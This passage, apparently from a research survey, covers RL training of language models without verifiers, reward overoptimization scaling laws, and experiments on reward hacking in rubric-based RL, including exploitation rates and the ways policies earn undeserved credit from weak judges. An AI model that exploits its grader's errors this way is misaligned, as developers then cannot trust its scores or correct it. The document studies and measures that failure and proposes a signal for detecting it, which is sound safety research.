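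He gave 90% odds that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining risk to events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories. The rest seems to come from tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. If AI falls short on such tasks, he still expects it to do all the checkable tasks and many of the others.

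Patel objected that somebody who believed in generalization wouldn't need to stress verification so much, since people get better at both kinds of task. Amodei replied that generalization was why he was almost sure. He offered no measurements, and he runs a company that sells these models. He also counts "subjective" rewards, such as those based on human preferences, among the objectives that scale, so any generalization he sees at Anthropic may come partly from training that used them.

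### Training without a verifier

Su and colleagues used a judge, not a program, to match the policy's answers to known ones. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, remove that judge too. Zhou, Liu and colleagues presented the method, VeriFree, at ICLR in 2026. It works as follows:

1. The policy reads a question and writes out its reasoning, stopping just before the final answer.
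2. A program inserts the reference answer at that point.
3. The policy's own next-token probabilities give the chance that it would have written exactly that answer. This chance is the reward.
4. Training makes reasoning with an above-average reward more likely. It also raises the probability of the reference answer after that reasoning, by an amount proportional to the reward.

The method follows from ordinary RL in two lines. Let z be the reasoning, y the policy's answer and y* the reference. If y* is the only answer that earns 1, the average reward for reasoning z is

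Σ P(y | z) × [1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] = P(y* | z)

An automatic verifier estimates the average reward for a piece of reasoning from one sampled answer, while VeriFree calculates it directly from the probability of the reference answer. Suppose three pieces of reasoning give the reference answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. VeriFree subtracts from each the average of the other two, which leaves +0.6, −0.15 and −0.45. A verifier scoring one answer sampled after the first piece of reasoning would give it a reward of zero one time in five. Zhou, Liu and colleagues prove that VeriFree's training signal has the same average as the verifier's and never more random variation.

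The weighting in the fourth step also matters. If the policy reasons its way to 7 apples when the answer is 6, two earlier methods of this type would still train it to write "6" after that reasoning, which teaches it that its reasoning and answer needn't agree. VeriFree gives this example little weight because the probability of "6" at that point is low.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. They compared VeriFree with RL that used a small judge to check answers against reference answers. They measured the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on two multiple-choice sets.

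| Test | Model size (parameters) | Before RL | RL with a judge | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1.7 billion | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4 billion | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8 billion | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| SuperGPQA | 1.7 billion | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| SuperGPQA | 4 billion | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| SuperGPQA | 8 billion | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree matches the judge without needing to run it. The gains were smaller in the less mathematical subjects. On MMLU-Pro, the largest model gained 10.3 points in mathematics, 5.9 in law and 3.9 in health.

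VeriFree needs no verifier, but it still needs a reference answer, because its reward is the probability of that answer. It also works best when the answer is short. Zhou, Liu and colleagues kept only questions with answers of fewer than seven tokens, mainly to improve the quality of the data. If the policy gives each token of the reference a probability of 0.9, a six-token answer has a probability of 53%, but a 200-token answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. *RLPR* (2025) avoids this length limit by using the probability of each token instead of the whole answer, but it also needs a reference answer.

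A further problem arises when a question has several correct answers. If the reference answer is 8/5, reasoning that leads confidently to "1.6" earns little reward. In a test on mathematics, adding equivalent answers to the training data improved the results slightly. But requests for advice or fiction have far too many good answers to list, and Zhang, Ding and colleagues conclude that neither method suits creative writing.

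### Transfer between checkable subjects

Zhou, Liu and colleagues also trained a policy on data with all the mathematics removed, and its mathematics scores still rose. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a lower bound on accuracy on new questions for policies trained on mathematics, code, database queries or general reasoning. Training on one subject raised the bound for a different subject in nine of the 12 pairings. The largest rise, 25.9 points, was on general reasoning after training on mathematics.

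Other studies find less transfer. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested 18 open models with up to 32 billion parameters before and after RL. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on average in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on medical, legal, financial and fact-checking questions. Results varied widely, and one model trained on code gained 30 points on code but lost 23 elsewhere.

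Because those models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on 40,000 questions each from mathematics, code and knowledge-based subjects. None of the three resulting models improved significantly overall outside its own subject. For mathematics, the gap between gains inside and outside the subject grew with training and then leveled off.

These results are weaker evidence against transfer than they first seem. Even training directly on knowledge questions made a model worse at them. When the researchers repeated the mathematics training on a different small model, its scores outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, a small but statistically significant gain.

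Transfer may depend as much on the starting model as on the training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Google's Gemma-3 on the same mathematics data. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds that RL on mathematics preserves a model's other skills better than training it to imitate written solutions, though it adds little to them. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that reasoning learned with verifiable rewards helps much less on general questions than on checkable reasoning.

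### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

All of those tests have answer keys, so they show transfer between subjects, not from checkable tasks to open-ended ones. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compared models trained to reason about mathematics with models trained to reason before answering ordinary requests. The second group, trained with a reward model on about 7,500 real user prompts, scored 10 to 25 points higher on average across three chat benchmarks and one creative writing benchmark.

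The lead shows that mathematics is a poor substitute for direct practice, but mathematics may still contribute something. With the same reward model and prompts, policies that reasoned before answering scored 3 to 8 points higher on the chat benchmarks than policies that answered at once. These scores may be unreliable because language models do the grading. On one benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 50.4, while GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored 46.2.

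Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran the best-controlled test. They trained one 4-billion-parameter model several times with the same RL algorithm and 5,000 prompts per run, and varied only the prompts and the reward. They evaluated the results on MATH500, which has an answer key, on HumanEval, which tests code, and on two chat tests, in which a language model compares the trained model's replies with those of another model.

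| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, with known answers | Small judge with reference | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, with known answers | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
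| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a program as the only grader transferred to chat, producing 71% of the Arena-Hard gain that chat training produced and 45% of the AlpacaEval gain. Some of this transfer may come from learning to give a complete reply, which any RL might teach because the starting model had no training in answering users. The gap between math and chat training persisted in an 8-billion-parameter model. It also persisted when Gemini 3.8 Flash did the grading, though it shrank from 15.2 to 7.7 points on Arena-Hard.

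The last row counts somewhat against the view that judges are a side issue. The policy trained on chat was trained without reference answers, yet it did about as well on MATH500 and HumanEval as the policy trained on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already recognize sound reasoning. The program's policy kept an advantage only on the hardest contest problems, scoring 14.3% against the chat policy's 11.7%. But each run lasted only 60 steps, and hacking took longer than that to appear in the CHERRL experiments, so a longer run might have favored the program.

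A policy trained first on mathematics with the program and then on chat with the reward model scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than either kind of training achieved alone. But its AlpacaEval score of 48.8 was well below the 61.2 from chat training alone.

Training small models on a wider range of checkable tasks has not closed the gap in chat, although Amodei's comparison with GPT-2 suggests it would. General-Reasoner-4B, which Yin and colleagues include for comparison, was trained on 230,000 questions from many subjects. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, almost the same as the policy they trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Much larger models may behave differently, but their developers often use reward models as well, as DeepSeek did in the last stage of R1's training, so these models' skill at open-ended work is weak evidence that checkable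 tasks produced it.

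## How far a judge's score can be optimized before quality falls

DeepSeek limited R1's training against a reward model to 400 steps to avoid reward hacking. Finding such a limit by trial and error is expensive, and it requires a reference score accurate enough to show when quality starts to fall. Several research groups have therefore looked for formulas that predict how far a policy can move from its starting point before its reference score peaks, and how high the peak will be.

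The formulas use KL divergence to measure how far the policy has moved. This is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become, averaged over the optimized policy's answers. A policy that drops the worse half of its answers and gives the rest twice as often has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

### A large reward model in place of the human

The founding experiment is the one in which Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labelers:

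1. The large model, with 6 billion parameters, compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always preferred the one it scored higher.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels. The smallest had 3 million parameters and the largest 3 billion.
3. They optimized a policy against each small model, with either best-of-n or RL.
4. The large model scored the resulting answers, which gave the reference score.

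The rise and fall of the reference score followed a different curve under each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in reference score over the starting policy was

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

RL: gain = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula still fit. They did not test the form of the RL formula this way, and it cannot hold near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

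The coefficients depend mainly on the reward model. As the reward model grew, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its size, while in RL a single value of α fitted every size. More training comparisons also helped, though less smoothly, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its reference score peaked at almost the same divergence.

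Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true quality only 1 point above average. Such noise makes quality rise more slowly than the score, which lowers α, but it can't make quality fall. They think quality falls when optimization reaches answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

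The curves are averages over many questions, and results for a single question can be much less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model picked "A sponge" from 10 draws, with a reference score of 0.48. From 100 draws it picked a description of a tornado, which had a much higher training score but a reference score of −0.34. From 30,000 draws it picked a pothole, with a reference score of 0.55. The reference model scored the pothole above the sponge because it is only a substitute for human judgment.

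### How far best-of-n moves a policy

The divergence of best-of-n follows from n alone. Line up all the answers the policy could give in order of their scores, and let u be an answer's position on this line, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the line. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. The slope of uⁿ is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so this is how many times more likely best-of-n makes an answer at position u. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

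KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u)

For the best of n draws, the average of log u is −1/n, and so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this common formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. The formula is accurate when the policy is unlikely to draw the same answer twice, which is normally true of essays and medical advice. If a policy has only two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n is.

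Ties in a judge's scores also limit how far best-of-n can optimize. The judge in the earlier example accepted 18% of answers and gave them all the same score, so best-of-n could at most restrict the policy to those answers, a divergence of log(1/0.18), or 1.7 nats, from the original policy. This is why the success rate leveled off and never fell.

Quality can fall when the judge gives finer scores. The table uses the best-of-n formula with illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

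| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in reference score | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 54% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 | 79% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 | 94% |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 | 81% |
| 2 × 10¹¹ | 25.0 | 0 | 0% |

Sixteen draws capture most of the available gain. The gain peaks at d = α/2β = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 draws, and returns to zero only at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, each further nat requires 2.7 times as many draws, so a developer would run out of money long before best-of-n seriously reduced quality.

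The example also suggests that, for ordinary uses of best-of-n, ranking typical answers well matters more for a judge than staying reliable on extreme ones. At n = 16, raising α by 20% raises the gain by 27%, while halving β raises it by only 19%.

Best-of-n sampling limits how far a judge's score can be optimized only while the policy stays unchanged. Some developers, including Meta with Llama 2, have trained a policy on its own best-of-n answers. If they repeat this, each round starts from the policy the last one produced, so the policy can keep moving further from the original.

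### Why long RL runs go further wrong

RL works in that cumulative way from the start, because each step modifies the policy that the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty on divergence, the policy's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d, the square root of the divergence, grows roughly in proportion to the steps. In the RL formula, the gain peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at log d = α/β, which is e (about 2.7) times the distance at the peak. A run x times as long as the best run therefore keeps a share x(1 − log x) of the peak gain, whatever the values of α and β.

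| Length of the run, relative to the best | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| ¼ | 60% |
| ½ | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 0% |
| 3 | −30% |

In RL, stopping far too early loses little of the possible gain, but training for three times the best length leaves the policy worse than before training. In best-of-n sampling, losing the whole gain took 140 million times as many draws as reaching the peak. The RL calculation assumes that the divergence keeps growing at the same rate and that the formula still holds well past the peak, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between the two methods.

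Gao and colleagues found that RL needs far more divergence than best-of-n to improve a policy and also to make it worse. A policy can change in ways that affect neither the training score nor the reference score, such as preferring one synonym to another, and every such change adds to the divergence. Ten nats of divergence therefore represent much less optimization with RL than with best-of-n. The methods look more alike when the reference score is plotted against the training score, although RL starts with a wider gap between the two scores and then reaches a higher peak.

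Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the initial model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty slowed this divergence but did not improve the reference score the policy reached at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They caution that the result could depend on their training settings.

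Gao and colleagues also used the RL formula to estimate the effect of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model during the run. If k retrained models each cover an equal part of the distance, the gain increases by βd log k, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. They assume that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up, and they expect the estimate to fail once the rounds become too short. Retraining recovers none of the gain lost to random noise, because α doesn't change.

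### The same curve without a reward model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with the starting policy. Since there are no reward model errors to exploit, one might expect no overoptimization.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found overoptimization in DPO and two related methods. They used each method to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and tried seven settings for how strictly training holds the policy near its starting point. GPT-4 then judged how often the trained model's summaries beat those in the dataset. Under all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved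 further from its starting point. When the policy was freer to move, it often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

Gao's RL formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence itself. But a quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't show which formula is right.

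Unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiment, policy size made a clear difference. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, and the largest held up best. One likely reason is that a policy trained with DPO must also learn what people prefer, as a reward model would, so a larger policy is also a better judge. Rafailov and colleagues also found that weaker models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the fall in quality.

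DPO implies a score for every answer, so the researchers could check how often that score ranked pairs of answers correctly. For DPO and a related method, this accuracy had little or no relation to the quality of the policy's summaries. The sceptics' warning about testing a judge on ordinary answers seems to apply here too.

### When comparisons are the limit

The coefficients in Gao's formulas come from fitting a curve after the experiment, so they can't tell a developer in advance how many comparisons to buy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a September paper from MIT, derive how the gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, and the allowed divergence, K. Apart from a constant, they find that

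gain ≈ √min(log M, K)

The smaller of two quantities, how far the policy has moved and how much data there is, sets the limit, so increasing only the larger one won't help.

In their model, the quality of each possible answer is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each question, a fraction p of all answers are relevant. The developer chooses M pairs of answers without knowing their quality and learns which answer in each pair is better. A policy then uses these comparisons to pick a relevant answer, but it can move at most K nats from a starting policy that doesn't depend on quality.

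The proof has two halves. The first limits the gain by the divergence. The starting policy has an average gain of zero. For a quantity that follows a bell curve, a standard inequality shows that moving K nats can raise the average by at most

K/t + tσ²/2

for any positive number t. The lowest value of this limit occurs at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second half uses the amount of data to limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the policy has no information about any others, so its best estimate of their quality is the average. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the question. Even with perfect information about their quality, the policy could do no better than pick the best one. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so the gain is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

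Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to these limits. The developer takes about √(2M) answers and ranks them perfectly by comparing every pair, which uses no more than M comparisons. The policy then applies best-of-n to this smaller set, drawing up to e^K of the relevant answers at random and giving the highest-ranked, which uses at most K nats. Since log √M is half of log M, the result falls short of the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2 when both budgets are large.

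When data is the limit, the gain grows as the square root of the logarithm of the effective number of comparisons, pM, so doubling the gain requires raising that number to its fourth power. A developer with 1,000 effective comparisons would need a trillion to double the gain, and a million would raise it by only 41%. If all 66,000 of DeepSeek's comparisons were relevant to every question, doubling the gain would take about 2 × 10¹⁹. The effective number of comparisons also limits how hard to optimize, because the useful number of draws in best-of-n grows at most in proportion to it.

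To test the law, the researchers updated Gao and colleagues' set-up. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied labels in place of a human, and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from them. The researchers trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons in each setting. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest average reference gain that best-of-n reached. The table compares four curves for the smallest reward model. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, and the last column shows what each curve would imply for doubling the gain if it started from zero.

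| Gain grows with | R² | Comparisons needed to double the gain |
|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | M⁴ |
| log M | 0.990 | M² |
| √M | 0.803 | 4M |
| M | 0.571 | 2M |

R² for the √log M curve was between 0.97 and 0.99 across all three sizes, and about 0.95 to 0.96 with noise that changed about a third of the labels. Results were similar when best-of-n was replaced with *tilting*, a calculation of what ideal RL with a KL penalty would produce.

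The experiment clearly shows that gains slow sharply as data grows, but it is weaker evidence for the fourth power. For the smallest reward model, a statistical test couldn't tell whether gains grow as √log M or log M. Doubling the gain from M comparisons would take M⁴ comparisons in the first case and M² in the second. Results for the two larger models favored √log M when the labels had no noise. Each fitted curve also had a free constant, so doubling the gain could take more or fewer comparisons than the table implies.

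Some of the theory's assumptions are also unrealistic. Similar essays tend to be similar in quality, but the theory assumes that each answer's quality is independent and accounts for the similarity only through p. It also assumes bell-shaped reference scores, and the real ones were not quite bell-shaped, though the law still fitted them. The law requires the developer to choose all the pairs in advance, so it doesn't cover collecting new comparisons on the answers that the policy has learned to give. It describes the height of the peak, not how quickly quality falls beyond it. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test the law with human preferences or a policy trained by RL.

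### Rare, enormous errors

All of these results use divergence to measure how much optimization has taken place. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that for some judges a policy can reach any training score with almost no divergence. The paper treats the training score as the sum of true quality and an error, and the result depends on how often the judge makes extreme errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

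Suppose the chance that a judge's error on an answer exceeds t is 1/t³ for one judge, which is heavy-tailed, and e⁻ᵗ for another, which is light-tailed. If a policy raises the share of answers with an error above t to 1/t and changes nothing else, the average training score rises by about 1 or more with either judge.

| Error threshold (t) | New share of such answers | Divergence, heavy tail (nats) | Divergence, light tail (nats) |
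|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With the light-tailed judge, the policy always has to diverge from its starting point by close to one nat. With the heavy-tailed one, the required divergence shrinks towards zero, because huge errors are common enough that the policy has to make them only slightly more frequent. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed training score, and any chosen average score and KL divergence, some policy exceeds that average while staying within that divergence. If quality itself is light-tailed, a policy that has barely moved is no better than the one it started from, so a KL penalty or limit can't rule out policies that score highly without being better.

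The theorem proves that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. In the last row, the starting policy gives the exploitable answers about once in a trillion attempts, so RL would almost certainly never sample one.

Optimizing a judge's score can stop improving quality even when the judge's errors are light-tailed, if those errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. The fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured is consistent with this proof only if their reward models' errors were heavy-tailed or depended on quality. Kwa and colleagues favor the second explanation. In one of their examples, a judge makes random errors on answers within one standard deviation of average quality and no errors on the rest. The highest scores then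 go almost entirely to middling answers with large positive errors. However hard a policy optimizes this score, its average quality ends up at most one standard deviation above the original average, even though the judge's errors average zero at every level of quality.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a small chat model followed a bell curve fairly closely, and results on random text were mostly consistent with light tails. A search found a string that the larger reward model overrated, but the string was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so worse cases could exist.

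A judge that answers yes or no, gives marks from 1 to 10, or reports the share of a rubric's points can't produce this failure, because its scores have a maximum. Overoptimization is still possible. In the sceptics' example, a flaw in an idealized judge came to dominate the policy's behavior even though the judge never gave a score above 1.

### What is known for judges that reason or use rubrics

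These laws all come from work on reward models that output a single number, or on DPO, which has no separate judge. Nobody seems to have fitted Gao's formulas or the MIT law to a judge that reasons in writing or grades by rubric. Experiments by CHERRL and by Kenton and colleagues showed that overoptimization also occurs with such judges. But CHERRL reported the start of hacking by training step, not by divergence, so its results can't be placed on these curves.

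For language-model judges, the best available numbers concern the start of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive a formula for small divergences that has the same shape as Gao's for best-of-n, A√K + BK. Its first coefficient has a simple meaning:

A = √2 × (correlation between score and quality) × (standard deviation of quality)

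When a judge's scores correlate perfectly with quality, the first term equals the MIT limit of σ√(2K). At a correlation of 0.5, the initial slope is half as steep.

To predict how well a judge selects answers, its correlation with reference scores has to be measured among answers to the same question. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions from a public chat site. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Much of this came from questions on which all the answers were good or all were poor, which doesn't help in choosing among them. Among answers to the same question, the correlation was 0.27, and picking the highest-scoring answer captured 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have achieved. If both scores followed bell curves, the share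 would equal the correlation, or 27%. Ties probably explain part of the shortfall, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs.

Asking GPT-5 which of two answers was better, instead of having it score each separately, raised the captured gain from 21% to 61% on a separate set of 7,000 pairs. Some of those pairs were very easy, which inflates both figures. A change like this makes quality rise faster at the start of optimization, but Landesberg did not test repeated optimization, so the results don't show where quality would begin to fall.

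*Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of AI research agents, also finds that judges are less accurate when they must pick the one sound attempt from among four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compare it with a single flawed one. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because each extra alternative gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

Choi and colleagues tested their formula with GPT-4o as the judge and human ratings of summaries as the reference. They fitted A and B on 30% of the summaries and predicted the gain on the rest more accurately than with the first term alone. This is the closest thing to an optimization law checked on a language-model judge against human ratings, but it covers divergences only up to 0.10 nats, and best-of-2 already reaches 0.19 nats on long answers. Choi and colleagues make no prediction beyond that range. In a small test with DPO training,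 the policy achieved only about half the gain that their idealized calculation gives at the same divergence.

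## Whether a stronger judge solves the problem

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality held up better under optimization when the reward model was larger. A developer whose policy exploits its judge could therefore switch to a stronger judge. This is expensive, because the judge reads every answer the policy produces in training. It works only if the stronger judge's remaining errors are harder to exploit, not just rarer.

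### One policy, two judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues developed their rubric rewards, tested a stronger judge directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they compared two runs that differed only in the judge. One used GPT-4o-mini, as Gunjal and colleagues had done, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that costs much more to run.

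Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the policy's replies against the same rubrics to provide a reference score. Both scores use the same replies and criteria, so any gap between them comes from the judges.

On replies from the untrained policy, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with this panel's majority on 92% of the marks in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Training exploits a judge's undeserved credit, which made up about 5% of all marks for GPT-OSS-120B. For GPT-4o-mini it was 10% in medicine and 20% in science.

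To follow this during training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked only at criteria that the judge credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. The *exploitation rate* is

(points for new credits that all three reference judges reject) / (points for all new credits)

Suppose that at step 100 the judge credits the reply about the feverish child only for naming the emergency signs. At step 125 it also credits the policy's new reply for asking about fluids (3 points) and avoiding jargon (2 points). If the new reply never asks about fluids and all three reference judges reject only that credit, the exploitation rate is 3 of the 5 newly credited points, or 60%. A credit that any of the three accepts doesn't count as exploitation, so Mahmoud and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound.

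| Subject | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two-thirds of the policy's newly earned points were undeserved. The strong judge made the same kind of mistake throughout training, but such mistakes did not become the main source of the policy's new points.

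The rate can rise even if the policy isn't learning to exploit the judge. The policy writes new replies at each checkpoint, so a judge's random mistakes also appear as new credits. If each interval produced 4 points of undeserved credit and 6 points of genuine credit, the rate would be 40%. If genuine credit then fell to 2 points because the policy had stopped improving, the rate would rise to 67%, even though undeserved credit stayed at 4 points.

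Scores from HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians, are firmer evidence that something went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell. The researchers reported a loss of 25% of the gain, but their scores work out to about 19%. With the strong judge, the policy kept about 97% of its best gain. The two policies were never more than about a point apart in the first 200 steps, so the strong judge was mainly useful because it allowed a longer run. Stopping the weak-judge run at its peak would have left the policy 2.6 points below the best score reached with the strong judge.

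Using a larger policy didn't reduce exploitation. The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These policies had higher reference scores, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each run used a single random seed, so the exact figures could change in a repeat, but the pattern held in both subjects and at all three policy sizes.

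The reference judges are also models, and the researchers checked them against medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks in each subject. The scoring measure weights "met" and "not met" equally, and 100 is perfect. The three reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 80, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel did, and some of the 15–21% of credits that the panel rejected may have been the panel's mistakes. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. That is only four to six points below the strong judge, yet only the weak judge's run went wrong.

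### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the training judge gave and the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 read each judge's explanation and described what the training judge had failed to enforce, without mentioning the subject. The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The examples below are invented.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly earns it |
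|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for part of a criterion | 36.0% | Names the emergency signs and gives the number to call | Names the signs only |
| Credit for something unstated | 34.6% | Explains why fluids matter in a fever | Recommends fluids without a reason |
| Credit for something merely related | 29.4% | States the minimum interval between doses | Tells the parent to be careful with doses |

In each case the reply is close to what the criterion asks for, and a careless human marker might well let it pass. These errors are much less obvious than the full marks given to empty replies in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

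The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from the task of checking rubrics, not from the blind spots of a particular model. The proportions could also be similar because one model, GPT-5.4, described all the errors, perhaps in similar terms.

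The same prompt asked each judge to mark all of a question's criteria in one call, which Rao and Callison-Burch avoid. This seems to have made little difference here, since grading each criterion separately changed agreement with the experts on the medical marks by less than 1.5 points.

### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Checking for exploitation this way takes three calls to frontier models for every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a signal that needs no outside judge. It compares what the policy writes when it can see the rubric with what it would write without it:

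1. Put a question's rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten replies.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those replies with the rubric in view.
3. Calculate the same average for the same replies with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, and average over 300 questions.

The paper calls this difference the *self-internalization gap*. If the average log-probability is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4, which makes a typical token about a third less likely when the policy can't see the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it, the gap rises towards zero.

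Replies written with access to the rubric are a good target. In medicine, the original policy had a reference score of 0.75 when it could read the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

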